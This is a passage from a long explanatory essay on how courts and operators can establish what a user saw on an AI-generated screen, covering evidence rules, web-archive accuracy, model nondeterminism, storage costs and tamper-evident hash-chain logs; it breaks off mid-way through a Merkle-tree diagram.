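Ten of the 12 named plaintiffs stayed in court. Better records would not have helped PayPal against every one of them, because for the 2016–2018 group the screenshots were good enough and the problem was the design. When the judge accepted the archive's screenshots, it was mainly because the plaintiffs had offered no competent evidence against them, so the ruling settles little about how accurate web archives are.

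The 2020 page had two checkboxes, one for the terms and one for marketing emails. PayPal argued that users self-evidently had to tick the first. But the second was most likely optional, nothing on the page distinguished the two, and the judge had to draw inferences in the users' favour. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a video or an engineer's testimony would have settled whether the first box was mandatory. The pension provider could lose a good argument in the same way. If its panel kept the approve button inactive until the saver had scrolled down to the exit charge, that would be powerful evidence, but a still image would not show it.

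### From the version to the viewer

Neither company had a recording of any plaintiff's screen. Each tried to prove what the user saw by an inference with three premises:

1. Everyone who took a given route through the site at a given time got the same page.
2. A faithful copy of that page exists.
3. This user took that route at that time.

If all three hold, the user got the page shown in the copy. Orrick accepted that two versions can count as the same page if the features that matter are essentially identical. The notice must be equally easy to see in both.

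Eventbrite's 2016 images failed because they were copies from the wrong time, and PayPal's 2015 evidence failed because the court had no copy of the page. Other evidence failed because it didn't establish which route the user had taken. Eventbrite had no record of the purchase Piceno described, so he could have used any of its three checkouts. PayPal's 2019 screenshot may have been accurate, but it showed a route that apparently none of the plaintiffs had taken.

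The festival's payment setting showed that desktop buyers in February 2020 had seen two different checkout pages, not one. Eventbrite could still infer which page a buyer saw by narrowing the group to desktop buyers for events that accepted Affirm. This worked because fixed code chose the page, so an engineer could look up the setting and say which page the code would have chosen.

The engineer cannot use that fix when a model generates the interface. The pension provider can narrow the group to savers in the same fund, with the same phone, who asked the same question in the same week, but the model may still have put the exit charge above the button for one of them and below it for another. The provider therefore needs a copy of the panel this particular saver got. Its log can still show that she was on a panel at 10:14 and clicked, but without that copy the log cannot establish what she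 saw.

Orrick's remark about burden also applies differently to generated panels. If each panel is a new design, the pension provider has to save two million images instead of 24 over two years. That may well be manageable, but the provider has to save each image when the panel is shown, because no engineer can later work out from the code what the model produced.

An engineer could still testify to the version of the app and the components it contained. If ordinary code, not the model, always placed the exit charge directly above the approve button, she could also swear that every panel had it there. Everybody got the same page as far as that feature is concerned, so the old inference works as it did for Eventbrite. A written instruction telling the model to put the charge there is weaker evidence, because a model may not follow it every time.

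The provider might also argue from how often its panels showed the exit charge. Suppose it had kept a random sample of 1,000 panels from that week, and 970 of them showed the charge as soon as they opened. The saver's panel probably did too, and a civil claim generally has to be proved only as more likely than not. Rule 406 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an organisation's routine practice as proof of what it did on a particular occasion. For example, a firm can prove that it posted a letter by describing how its post room works.

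But courts are wary of deciding a case on a percentage alone, and they would have good reason to be wary here, because the 97% describes all savers. Most of the 30 exceptions might be people like this saver, who had a small phone and a fund with an exit charge. The provider would do better to count only panels that match her situation, if it has enough of them.

### Which version of a linked document

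Lawyers have faced a related problem in discovery. An email attachment is a fixed copy of a file, so anyone who later finds the email can see what the recipient received. Many companies now send links to shared documents instead, and people keep editing those documents. When a company hands over the email three years later, the link may open a document whose figures have changed since the email was sent.

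Passengers who sued Uber over sexual assaults by drivers asked for the documents linked in Uber's emails, as they were when each email was sent. In *In re Uber* (April 2024), Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ruled that for emails still in active Google accounts, Uber had to produce the version that probably existed at that time, as far as reasonably feasible. Uber could not do this automatically for emails it had moved to Google's archive, Vault. For those, she let the passengers choose up to 200 links for Uber to trace.

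Within weeks, other judges required parties to produce less. A magistrate judge in the same district released StubHub, the ticket marketplace, from its agreement to produce emails together with the documents they linked to, because it usually could not do so. In a case about insulin prices, a New Jersey court declined to adopt a general rule treating links as attachments and left the plaintiffs to request particular documents.

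Even the version that Cisneros ordered shows only what the document contained when the sender sent the link. A colleague who opened the link three days later read whatever the document contained by then. To prove what that colleague saw, a lawyer would need the document's edit history and a record of when the colleague opened it. Shared documents often have an edit history, which made it possible to trace 200 of them, but a generated panel has one only if the operator decided to keep it.

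### Getting the record admitted

Before a court will consider a record, Rule 901 requires the party offering it to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. This standard is low, but whether the evidence meets it depends on what the party claims. Nobody disputed that Eventbrite had pictures of its pages from January 2016, but it failed to connect them to what Snow saw in 2018.

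Parties usually authenticate a record through a witness who knows about it, like Eventbrite's engineer. Since 2017, two provisions have let them use a signed certificate instead. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, such as the provider's server log, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, such as files taken from the saver's phone, and the certificate typically states that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side must get notice and can challenge either certificate. Together, the two certificates could bring the server log and the phone files into court without a witness. But if neither the log nor the files recorded where the exit charge was on the screen, the certificates would not prove its position.

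A third way, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal this provision. He argues that authentication is about whether a particular item is genuine, while the provision is about whether a system works, which the rules on expert evidence test much more strictly. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as reporter to the federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules, agrees that the provision confuses the two questions, but he advised against repeal because it might be needed for simple machines such as electric scales.

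*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, tested that worry on federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Only 19 discussed authentication under the provision, and almost all of them concerned phones, computers and similar devices, not scales. The party offering the evidence relied on the provision in only two of them. Thirteen mentioned the testimony of a knowledgeable witness as another way to authenticate the evidence. So repeal might change little, although the count leaves out every case in which a party used the provision without a dispute or a written opinion.

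The essay also found that some courts demand too much proof. In one case about a damaged roof, the court relied on an earlier ruling that required a party offering Google Earth images to prove that Google Earth is reliable and accurate. This requires much more than proving that the images came from Google Earth.

Authenticity and accuracy are harder to separate for a rebuilt screen. Suppose the provider feeds the stored description of the saver's panel to the old app and offers the resulting image as "the panel she saw". The image is what the provider claims only if the software rebuilt the panel correctly. Accuracy is then part of authenticity, so a provision that requires proof of accuracy looks less misplaced than Imwinkelried suggests.

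### Running the agent again

Now suppose the provider kept neither the panel nor its description. In 2028 an employee gives the saver's old question and account data to the 2026 version of the model, and gets a panel with the exit charge in bold above the button. The employee can easily authenticate this as a panel the model produced in 2028, but the provider wants the judge to conclude that the agent drew much the same panel in 2026.

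That is a conclusion about how a complicated system behaves, and it would be expert opinion if a person gave it from the witness stand. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule plainly covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it less clearly covers a machine's conclusion when the only witness is someone who ran the machine.

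The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that an AI system's faults may be hard to detect and that lawyers can't cross-examine the system. The draft therefore applies the reliability tests for expert testimony when a party offers AI output without an expert and the output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party would ordinarily have to bring an expert, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might suffice. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough.

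The draft's explanatory note lists points for judges to consider, including what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether someone has tested the process in circumstances like those of the case. The provider could run such a test by repeating several hundred old requests for which the original panels survive and counting how often the exit charge appears in the same position. The 2028 panel would have some value as evidence about one saver if the positions matched 99% of the time, but almost none if they matched 60% of the time.

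None of this should be necessary for a saved copy of the original panel. The provider would offer the copy as what the saver was shown, and the judge would not have to rely on the model's judgement. On a natural reading, the draft rule would not apply to the copy, because a witness who said "this was on her screen" would be reporting a fact. The provider would still have to prove that the copy was genuine and that this was the version displayed.

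Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would treat AI output as hearsay, subject to the usual exceptions (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them to prove that it is true. Bellin's example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty, which no current rule squarely forbids. Furman reports that the committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker.

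Bellin's change need not stop the saver from testifying about what she saw. If she testifies that the panel showed "no charges", she is trying to prove what the provider's agent told her, not that there were no charges. Courts don't treat a statement as hearsay when it is offered to prove only that it was made.

### Where the new rules stand

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published a first version in August 2025, and the comments were divided. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated evidence", was too broad.

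On May 7, 2026, the committee chose the narrower draft rule on artificial intelligence but decided to hear from technical experts in the autumn before publishing it for comment. The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay. Before the autumn meeting, LCJ argued in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that evidence might pass the test for admission and still leave the other side with no expert to cross-examine at trial.

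The committee met in Boston on October 15. Bellin's abstract, posted the same day, says the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports only that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee's parent body next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). In the meantime, a judge who receives a re-generated panel must apply the existing rules, and can still require an expert if the panel amounts to an opinion.

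The Boston meeting opened with a discussion of deepfakes, which matter here because a saver's screenshot may be the only picture of her panel. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Not everyone considers the problem urgent. In a survey of federal judges that drew 931 responses, 15 said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording in their court as a deepfake. Brinsa notes that this count can't include fakes that nobody questioned.

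The committee has a working draft of a rule for such disputes, Rule 901(c), but has not approved it. Under the draft, a provider that called the saver's screenshot a fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with AI. The saver would then have to persuade the judge that the screenshot was more likely than not genuine, and her own word would not ordinarily be enough.

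Capra has proposed a list of facts that could support the provider's challenge. Some are flaws in the item itself, but most concern its history, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a gap in who held the file, or a copy offered without the original. A genuine screenshot could have several of these problems if the person who saved it had sent it to herself through a messaging app and then changed phones.

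## Capturing, replaying and re-generating a past screen

Few users screenshot a panel they expect no trouble from, so in most disputes the image has to come from the operator. The operator can get one in three ways. In a capture, the software records the screen while it is displayed. A replay rebuilds the screen later from stored code, data and events, without running the model again. Re-generation runs the model again on its old inputs. Capture and replay are meant to recover the panel the saver saw, while re-generation makes a new panel that may not resemble it.

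### Taking a picture at the time

Suppose the pension app captures the screen on the saver's phone. Once the renderer has drawn the panel, the app saves the visible area as an image, adds the time and the panel's identifier, and uploads the file. It does this again when she scrolls and when she presses the button. A judge would want the last image because it shows whether the exit charge was in view when she pressed the button. One long image of the whole panel, like Eventbrite's images of its checkout, would not show which part was on her screen at that moment.

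A phone app can usually take pictures of its own window, but a web page has more trouble because browsers ask the user's permission before a page can record the screen. Uploading the recording can also fail. According to Datadog's *App performance*, the company's mobile recording software keeps data on the phone while there is no connection and sends it when a fast connection returns. If the saver deleted the app in the meantime, the recording would presumably be deleted too.

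A video also preserves the order in which things appeared, which an accident investigator needs, but it takes up far more storage than a few stills.

Instead of capturing the phone's screen, the operator can open the same panel in a browser on its own server and take a screenshot there. This is easier to run, but the screenshot shows the panel as the server rendered it, with its own fonts and window size. If the fee lookup failed on the saver's phone and left the exit charge blank, the server's screenshot could still show 4%.

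Two loads of the same page can produce different pictures, even on similar machines. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, looked for archived pages that did not match the originals. Existing methods, which compare screenshots or browser error messages, had a false-positive rate of around 70%. So a mismatch between a server's picture and a user's screenshot is weak evidence that either is fake.

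### Recording a session

Websites that want to know what visitors did mostly use session replay, which logs the page's contents instead of its pixels. Many of these products build on rrweb, an open-source tool. It works in four steps:

1. When the page has loaded, rrweb copies its document tree, the structure of headings, text and buttons that the browser has built from the code. The copy includes whatever the user has typed into forms. rrweb disables the scripts in the copy and tries to include the style sheets, which set colours and sizes.
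2. From then on it logs every change to the tree with a timestamp, along with scrolling, clicks and changes in window size.
3. The page sends the log to the operator's server at intervals, for example every ten seconds.
4. To watch the session, an investigator opens the log in a player, which rebuilds the first copy and applies the changes in order.

The investigator can pause the player at any second, so she could stop at the click and see whether the exit charge had appeared, which she couldn't tell from a compacted log.

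A session replay is still a reconstruction, since the investigator's browser draws the pixels. By default, rrweb doesn't store the content of images or the page's fonts. It also leaves out anything drawn on a canvas, an area that scripts paint directly, often to show charts. The contents of frames from another web address are missing too, unless a developer has installed rrweb inside each one. Assistants usually show an outside tool's panel in such a frame, so a default recording may have a blank box where the panel was.

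Privacy settings remove more from the recording. Sentry masks personal text by default, according to its *Performance overhead*, and the wiretap suits over session replay give operators good reason to leave masking on. A masked recording of the pension panel would show where the exit charge appeared but not its wording. The wording would have to come from the server's log, which doesn't record position. Together the two might be enough, if both use the same identifier for that line.

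Recorders also fail when a page is too large or changes too fast. TrueWatch's *Data integrity* lists a limit of 200,000 elements, or about 4 MiB, for one snapshot, and warns of lost data when rapid updates go on for too long. A pension panel has perhaps a hundred elements, so size is not a concern. A free-form page that streams in over a minute is harder to record because it changes the whole time.

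The player software also changes over time. When rrweb's testing tool saves a recording, the file loads the newest version of the player so that developers can see how a change in their code affects the replay. A party to a lawsuit would instead want the player from the date of the recording.

### Rebuilding a panel from its description

An operator whose agent sends component descriptions can store those instead. In 2028 an engineer would install the 2026 version of the app on a simulated phone and set it to the saver's window size, text size, language and colour theme. She would then replay the stored messages at their original intervals and stop at the click. She would need the messages with their times, the data values, the component library, the fonts and the phone's settings. She would also need the scroll position to know which part of the panel was in view.

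Anything the panel reads from the device has to return its old value as well. A panel that calculates "years to retirement" from today's date would be two years off if replayed in 2028. WS-DL's *Paper Summary* (2025), from a blog by web-archiving researchers, describes a system by Goel and colleagues that handles this for archived pages. At replay, the system makes the clock, the random-number generator and the device's characteristics return the same values as when the archive saved the page.

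Some vendors instead sell replay of an agent's state. Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* describes a journal of every change to that state, from which the operator can rebuild it exactly as it was at a given moment. In the pension case, this could prove that the 4% figure was in the agent's state, but not that the phone displayed it.

This method is hard to apply to Composer, the chat assistant in MIT's Mantis. Its stored chat text includes every panel's description, but the server sends panels only to apps that declare support for version 1 of the format. A developer can also switch the feature off, which returns the app to plain formatted text. Before drawing a panel, the app checks it against strict limits, such as 16 KiB of text, 32 components and 25 table rows. If the whole panel fails, the user sees a text substitute, but if only one component inside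 a stack fails, the app replaces it with a small warning and draws the rest.

Suppose the pension panel had worked this way and the exit-charge component had a formatting error. The saver would have seen the comparison, the approve button and a short warning in place of the charge, while the stored message contained the charge in full. An engineer could discover this by running the message through the 2026 version of the app, since the check gives the same result every time. If she used a 2028 version with looser rules, the charge might appear. Mantis helps by marking each message with the format the app and server agreed on, but its documentation mentions no log of whether the panel, the warning or the substitute appeared.

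### How accurate web archives are

Web archives have replayed old pages for decades, and researchers have measured how often the replayed page is wrong. An archive such as the Wayback Machine stores a page's code, images and data as separate files, which it may have collected on different days, and combines them when somebody opens the page.

*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) examined an archived weather forecast labelled December 9, 2004. The page needed 128 other files. The ones the archive had ranged from almost two months older than the page to eight years newer. One of them, a satellite image from nine months later, showed clear skies beside the page's icons for rain and cloud.

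They call a part coherent with its page if it existed in the same form when the archive saved the page. Let *P* be the time the archive saved the page, *S* the time it saved the part, and *M* the time the part last changed before *S*. If *M* ≤ *P* < *S*, the part is coherent, because it didn't change between *P* and *S*. If *P* < *M*, the part did not yet exist in that form at *P*. If the archive saved the part before the page, the part may have changed in between, and the dates alone don't show whether it did.

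The same test works for a pension panel. Suppose the provider stored the panel's description on December 1, 2026, but not the charge, which it looks up in its fee table in 2028. If the entry for the saver's fund last changed in June 2026, the panel would have fetched the same 4%. If the entry changed in May 2027, the provider needs an older copy of the table.

*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), by the same researchers, later measured how common the problem was. At most 38.7% of the archived pages were coherent, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Many of the errors would not matter in court, since even a wrong banner ad counts as an error.

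A more serious error can occur with pages that fetch their main text separately, as A2UI panels do, because they can be replayed with text from another date. From April 2015, CNN's home page loaded a skeleton first and then fetched its stories. The Wayback Machine often saved the skeleton without the stories, and at replay it inserted the stories it had from the nearest date. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) found almost 15,000 copies from the next 15 months whose stories were more than two days off, and some were off by as much as 90 days. In a sample of 600 copies, 45 had the same lead headline although the archive had saved them over a span of more than ten months. These pages look normal, so a reader would have to know the news of the day to notice the error. A panel with the wrong year's exit charge would look just as normal.

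An archive can also have every file and still display the page incorrectly. It has to rewrite the page's scripts to fetch files from the archive instead of the original site, and mistakes in the rewriting can remove content without an error message. In tests on 80,000 pages, Zhu and colleagues found that 15% of archived copies did not match the original for this reason. Fixing the four most common errors in the leading replay software reduced this to 9%.

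A replay can also change from one viewing to the next. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) tested this by opening 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days and computing a hash each time. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the page changes. The hash changed for 88.45% of the pages. Some causes were trivial, such as the banner that the archive adds at the top.

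An archived page can change after it is captured. *The Disintegration Loops* (Nelson, 2026) shows a page that looked different in 2026 than in 2019 because developers had improved the player, although the stored files had surely not changed. Nelson could document the difference only because he had taken screenshots. He also describes the first known case of a major archive maliciously altering a page, in which archive.today replaced a name in an old page with the name of a blogger who was quarrelling with the archive's webmaster.

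An operator has an advantage over an archive because it owns all the parts of the screen and can save them together when it displays them. It loses that advantage if it saves only the description and plans to look up the rest later.

### Asking the model again

An operator that kept neither a picture nor a description of the screen may still have the model's inputs. Re-running the model requires exactly what it received. *Agent Incident Forensics*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, lists the main items: the prompt after the software had inserted documents and tool results, the exact model version, the sampling settings, and the conversation as the software had trimmed it. The full chat transcript can be the wrong input because the software may cut parts of it before the model receives it. Mantis, for example, removes the code of old panels when a chat resumes.

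A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same text, though in practice it often doesn't.

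The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000 and 4, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A model performs a vast number of these additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

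Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, names batching as the main reason that identical requests to a model can produce different outputs. A server processes several users' requests together, and it splits up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one, which can change the result. The saver's panel can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at 10:14. Engineers had often blamed the parallel processors in a graphics chip for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication on the same chip gives an identical result however often one repeats it.

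The lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Both versions are true, so the difference is harmless there. The pension panel shows its items in the order its description lists them: comparison, approve, exit charge. If the model had given the last two almost equal probability after "comparison", a rounding difference could have put the exit charge above the approve button instead of below it.

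A single different token can also change the rest of a text, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of a text typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

### Making the model repeat itself

Engineers can remove the batch effect by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But the fix slows the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Gond and colleagues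 found that this mode could slow a server by 56% even if only one of 11 requests needed it, and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%.

Gond and colleagues propose a method with less overhead and name auditing as one of its uses. The server generates tokens at full speed, then checks a block of recent tokens by recomputing them with the additions in a fixed order. If a token differs, the server goes back to that point and continues. It runs the check only for requests that need repeatable output, so a pension provider could reserve it for panels with an approve button.

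Fixing the random seed, the starting number for the software's random choices, does not guarantee that re-generating a screen will reproduce the original. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the choice among tokens but has no effect on batching or rounding.

Caching, like batching, can make an agent's output vary. Servers store earlier calculations so that they don't have to process the same opening text twice. Agents rely on this heavily because they send the whole conversation again at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on 80 multi-step agent tasks at temperature zero, with one request at a time to rule out batching. With the cache off, every repeat was identical, including the probabilities. With it on, the model Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37.4% of tasks when it ran at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when its numbers were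 compressed to 4 bits, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware.

In a separate test on school mathematics, the cache turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. An operator who monitors only average quality would therefore not notice the problem. The request doesn't include the state of the cache, so a provider could store every prompt perfectly, repeat it on the same machine, and still get a different panel. When the researchers restored the cache to its earlier state, the outputs matched again, but ordinary operators don't save that state.

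All of these remedies must be in place when the saver asks her question. Switching on a repeatable mode in 2028 makes that year's runs match each other, but it doesn't make them match a run from 2026. The replay must also use the same chip and software, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different version of either may produce different numbers.

### When the old model is gone

Companies that sell access to models retire old versions, often within a few years. After that, an operator that rents its model can't run the old version, however good its logs are. A court might order the model's maker to load the old version again, if the maker has kept the files and the software to run them. An operator that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep its own copy but will also need suitable hardware to run it.

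Running old requests through the successor model can't establish what the old model put on the saver's screen. It is a sensible way to test the new model before switching, and tianpan.co recommends using a month of requests to see where the two models' decisions differ.

### What repeated runs can establish

A single re-run may prove little, but an operator can do many and count how often a result appears. *Audit & replay*, the documentation of a demonstration agent that arranges loans, describes such a test, which is re-generation despite the name. For each legal disclosure in a customer's case, the software gives the model the conversation up to that point, generates the next turn five times, and reports how often the disclosure appeared.

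The test has a flaw that would matter in court. Before each run, the software adds a line to the conversation stating that the next turn should present that particular disclosure. The customer's original conversation had no such line, so a perfect score may only mean that the model follows a direct instruction.

Five runs are also too few. If the true rate of disclosure is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is *p*⁵, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.55. A score of five out of five is therefore still compatible with an agent that leaves out the disclosure 45% of the time. By the same 5% standard, twenty out of twenty, the most the software allows, rules out rates below about 86%. Ruling out rates below 99% takes about 300 successes in a row. At the documented price of £0.0005 per run, 300 runs would cost 15 pence.

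Repeated runs produce a rate, however many the provider does. If the exit charge sits above the button in 600 of 1,000 runs, the agent has a design problem that a regulator could act on, but it is still unknown which kind of panel this saver got. Repeated runs are most informative about a single case when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the charge appeared in none of the 1,000 runs, the provider would struggle to persuade a judge that it had appeared in this saver's panel.

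*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against repeatable modes altogether, because the spread of a model's outputs matters more than any one fixed output. The argument has some merit for an auditor, since running a repeatable agent 1,000 times produces the same panel each time and doesn't show how close the agent came to producing another. But the saver's lawsuit is about one panel, so the spread is a poor substitute for a copy of it.

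### What it costs to keep everything

Operators may object that they can't store every screen. A service with a million users who each see 20 generated screens a day would accumulate 43.8 billion screens over six years (1,000,000 × 20 × 365 × 6). Screenshots, at an assumed 500 kB each, would fill 21.9 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), while component descriptions, at an assumed 20 kB each, would fill about 0.9 petabytes.

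Some of the alternatives can be estimated more firmly, from published sizes. A recorded browser session averages 5.3 MB, according to New Relic's *Additional information*, though the size varies a lot between sites. According to Archivarix's *Web Archive in 2026* (2026), the Wayback Machine held a trillion pages in over 100,000 terabytes in October 2025. That is about 100 kB a page. Mantis' limit of 16 KiB can serve as a ceiling for descriptions. The table assumes one recorded session per user per day and a price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, which is typical for ordinary cloud storage.

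| What the operator keeps | Size | Total after six years | Storage bill per year at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of each screen | 500 kB (assumed) | 21.9 petabytes | $6.0 million |
| Session recording, one a day | 5.3 MB | 11.6 petabytes | $3.2 million |
| Page with its files | 100 kB | 4.4 petabytes | $1.2 million |
| Component description | 16 KiB at most | 0.7 petabytes | $200,000 |
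| Hash of each screen | 32 bytes | 1.4 terabytes | $390 |

Screenshots therefore cost about $6 per user per year and descriptions about 20 cents. The hash is almost free, but it can only be used to check a saved copy, not to rebuild the screen. These figures leave out backups, staff and the work of finding records. Archive storage can cut the storage bill by 90% or more, but retrieving a file may take hours.

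Screenshots of the pension provider's two million panels would fill one terabyte and cost $23 a month to store, which a firm of that size can easily afford. At the same rates, storing screenshots for an assistant with a billion users would cost $6 billion a year, compared with $200 million for descriptions, so the choice of method matters a great deal at that scale.

Descriptions also compress well because they repeat the same component names. Amplitude's *Rebuilding session replay's delivery layer to be lighter on your page* explains that compressing recorded events together saves more space than compressing each one alone, because it can use patterns that run across events. PostHog's *Session replay architecture* describes packing many recordings into shared files, sorted by how long each customer wants to keep them.

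The parts that many panels share add little to the storage needed. The operator needs one copy of the app, fonts and component library for each version, and each panel's record can point to the right copy. If a new 100 MB version comes out every week, six years of versions take up about 31 GB, which costs less than a dollar a month to store.

The details most likely to be missing cost even less to store. The window size, the scroll position at the click, the app version and a list of the components the phone had drawn by then might take 200 bytes per screen. For all 43.8 billion screens, that is under nine terabytes, or about $2,400 a year. With these details and the stored description, the pension provider could work out whether the exit charge was in view when the saver pressed the button.

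## Showing that a record is unaltered and complete

The provider that stored the panel's description and the scroll position is also the defendant, and it has had two years to change these records. In Eventbrite's case, Judge Orrick accepted a sworn statement because nobody gave a specific reason to doubt it. If the saver has such a reason, cryptography can settle only some doubts about the provider's files.

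A trustworthy record needs four properties, and it can have some without the rest. Authenticity means that the record comes from whoever supposedly made it. Integrity means that nobody has altered it since. Completeness means that no record is missing. Accuracy means that the record matches what was on the screen.

Suppose the provider hands over a log that comes from its server, but an employee edited it in 2027 to move the exit charge from below the button to above it. The log is authentic but lacks integrity. Now suppose nobody altered the log, but the software never stored the error reports that phones sent when they failed to draw something. That log has integrity but is incomplete. Even if the provider had stored those reports, a bug could still have made the saver's phone draw the charge in white type on a white background without reporting an error. The log would then be complete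 but inaccurate. The saver's own screenshot may be accurate even if she can't prove where it came from.

A digital signature shows that a log came from the provider. The provider's server signs the log with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This protects against forgers outside the company, but the provider holds the secret key and can also sign a false log. The tools below matter most when the provider itself wants to falsify the log.

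### Hashes and hash chains

Here is an invented extract from the provider's log. The hashes are invented too, and shortened to two characters.

| Entry | Time | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:01 | Server sends the panel, with the exit charge below the approve button | 7c |
| 2 | 10:14:09 | Saver presses approve | 4b |
| 3 | 10:14:10 | Server orders the transfer | d2 |
| 4 | 10:31:40 | Saver writes, "What is this $2,000?" | 58 |

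The provider would like entry 1 to read "above" and entry 4 to disappear, because the question in entry 4 suggests that she hadn't noticed the charge. The record already lacks her phone's report at 10:14:03 that it couldn't display the exit charge, because the provider's software doesn't store such reports.

A hash is a fingerprint of a file, and the usual method, SHA-256, produces one with 64 characters. If the saver's lawyer had the hash of entry 1 from December 2026, she could hash the entry that the provider produces in 2028 and compare the two hashes. This comparison can't show that two images are nearly the same, because the provider's picture of the panel and the saver's screenshot will have different hashes if they differ by a single pixel.

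If the provider keeps the hashes next to the entries, it can change an entry and its hash together. A hash chain makes this harder because each hash also covers the one before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a log of an agent's decisions, which in simplified form is:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

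If the provider changes "below" to "above" in entry 1 and does nothing else, anyone who recomputes the chain will get, say, e1 where the log has 7c. But the provider can also recompute all four hashes in a fraction of a second, producing a new chain, such as e1, 90, 3a, c7, in which every link is correct. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that only a hash kept outside the system can expose such a rewrite. In this example, someone outside the provider must have received the original final hash, 58, in 2026. That hash covers all four entries, so the outsider doesn't need to see any of them.

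Dropping entry 4 is even easier, because the first three entries already form a correct chain ending in d2 and the provider has nothing to recompute. Researchers call this a truncation attack. Many defences assume the attacker is an intruder who breaks into a server and wants to remove her traces. The server changes its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so she can't forge entries from before her arrival. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that she can still cut entries off the end unless the file also carries a code computed over all of them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a system designed to prevent truncation fully. But these defences depend on the early keys staying secret, and a provider that sets up its own server can keep a copy of them.

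Entries can also be lost from the end by accident. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent may carry out an action and records each decision in a hash chain. In one test, the database used a common setting that makes it faster by confirming each entry slightly before saving it to disk. Shaw crashed the database in each of five runs. Every run lost at least one decision that the service had already announced, seven in total, and every chain still passed its check.

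The remedy is to save the record before answering, and to refuse to answer if saving fails. Shaw tested this rule in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and almost 156,000 requests, and no announced decision was missing from the record. A pension app could follow the same rule by showing the approve button only once the panel's record is saved. On a laptop, one chain could handle about 58 decisions a second. The pension provider draws a panel every 32 seconds on average, so one chain would be enough. The assistant with a million users and 20 screens each a day draws about 230 screens a second, so it would need several.

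### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain requires all its entries, and the provider can't show a court the records of 200,000 other savers. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs:

```
            root
          /      \
       H12        H34
      /   \      /   \
    H1     H2  H3     H4
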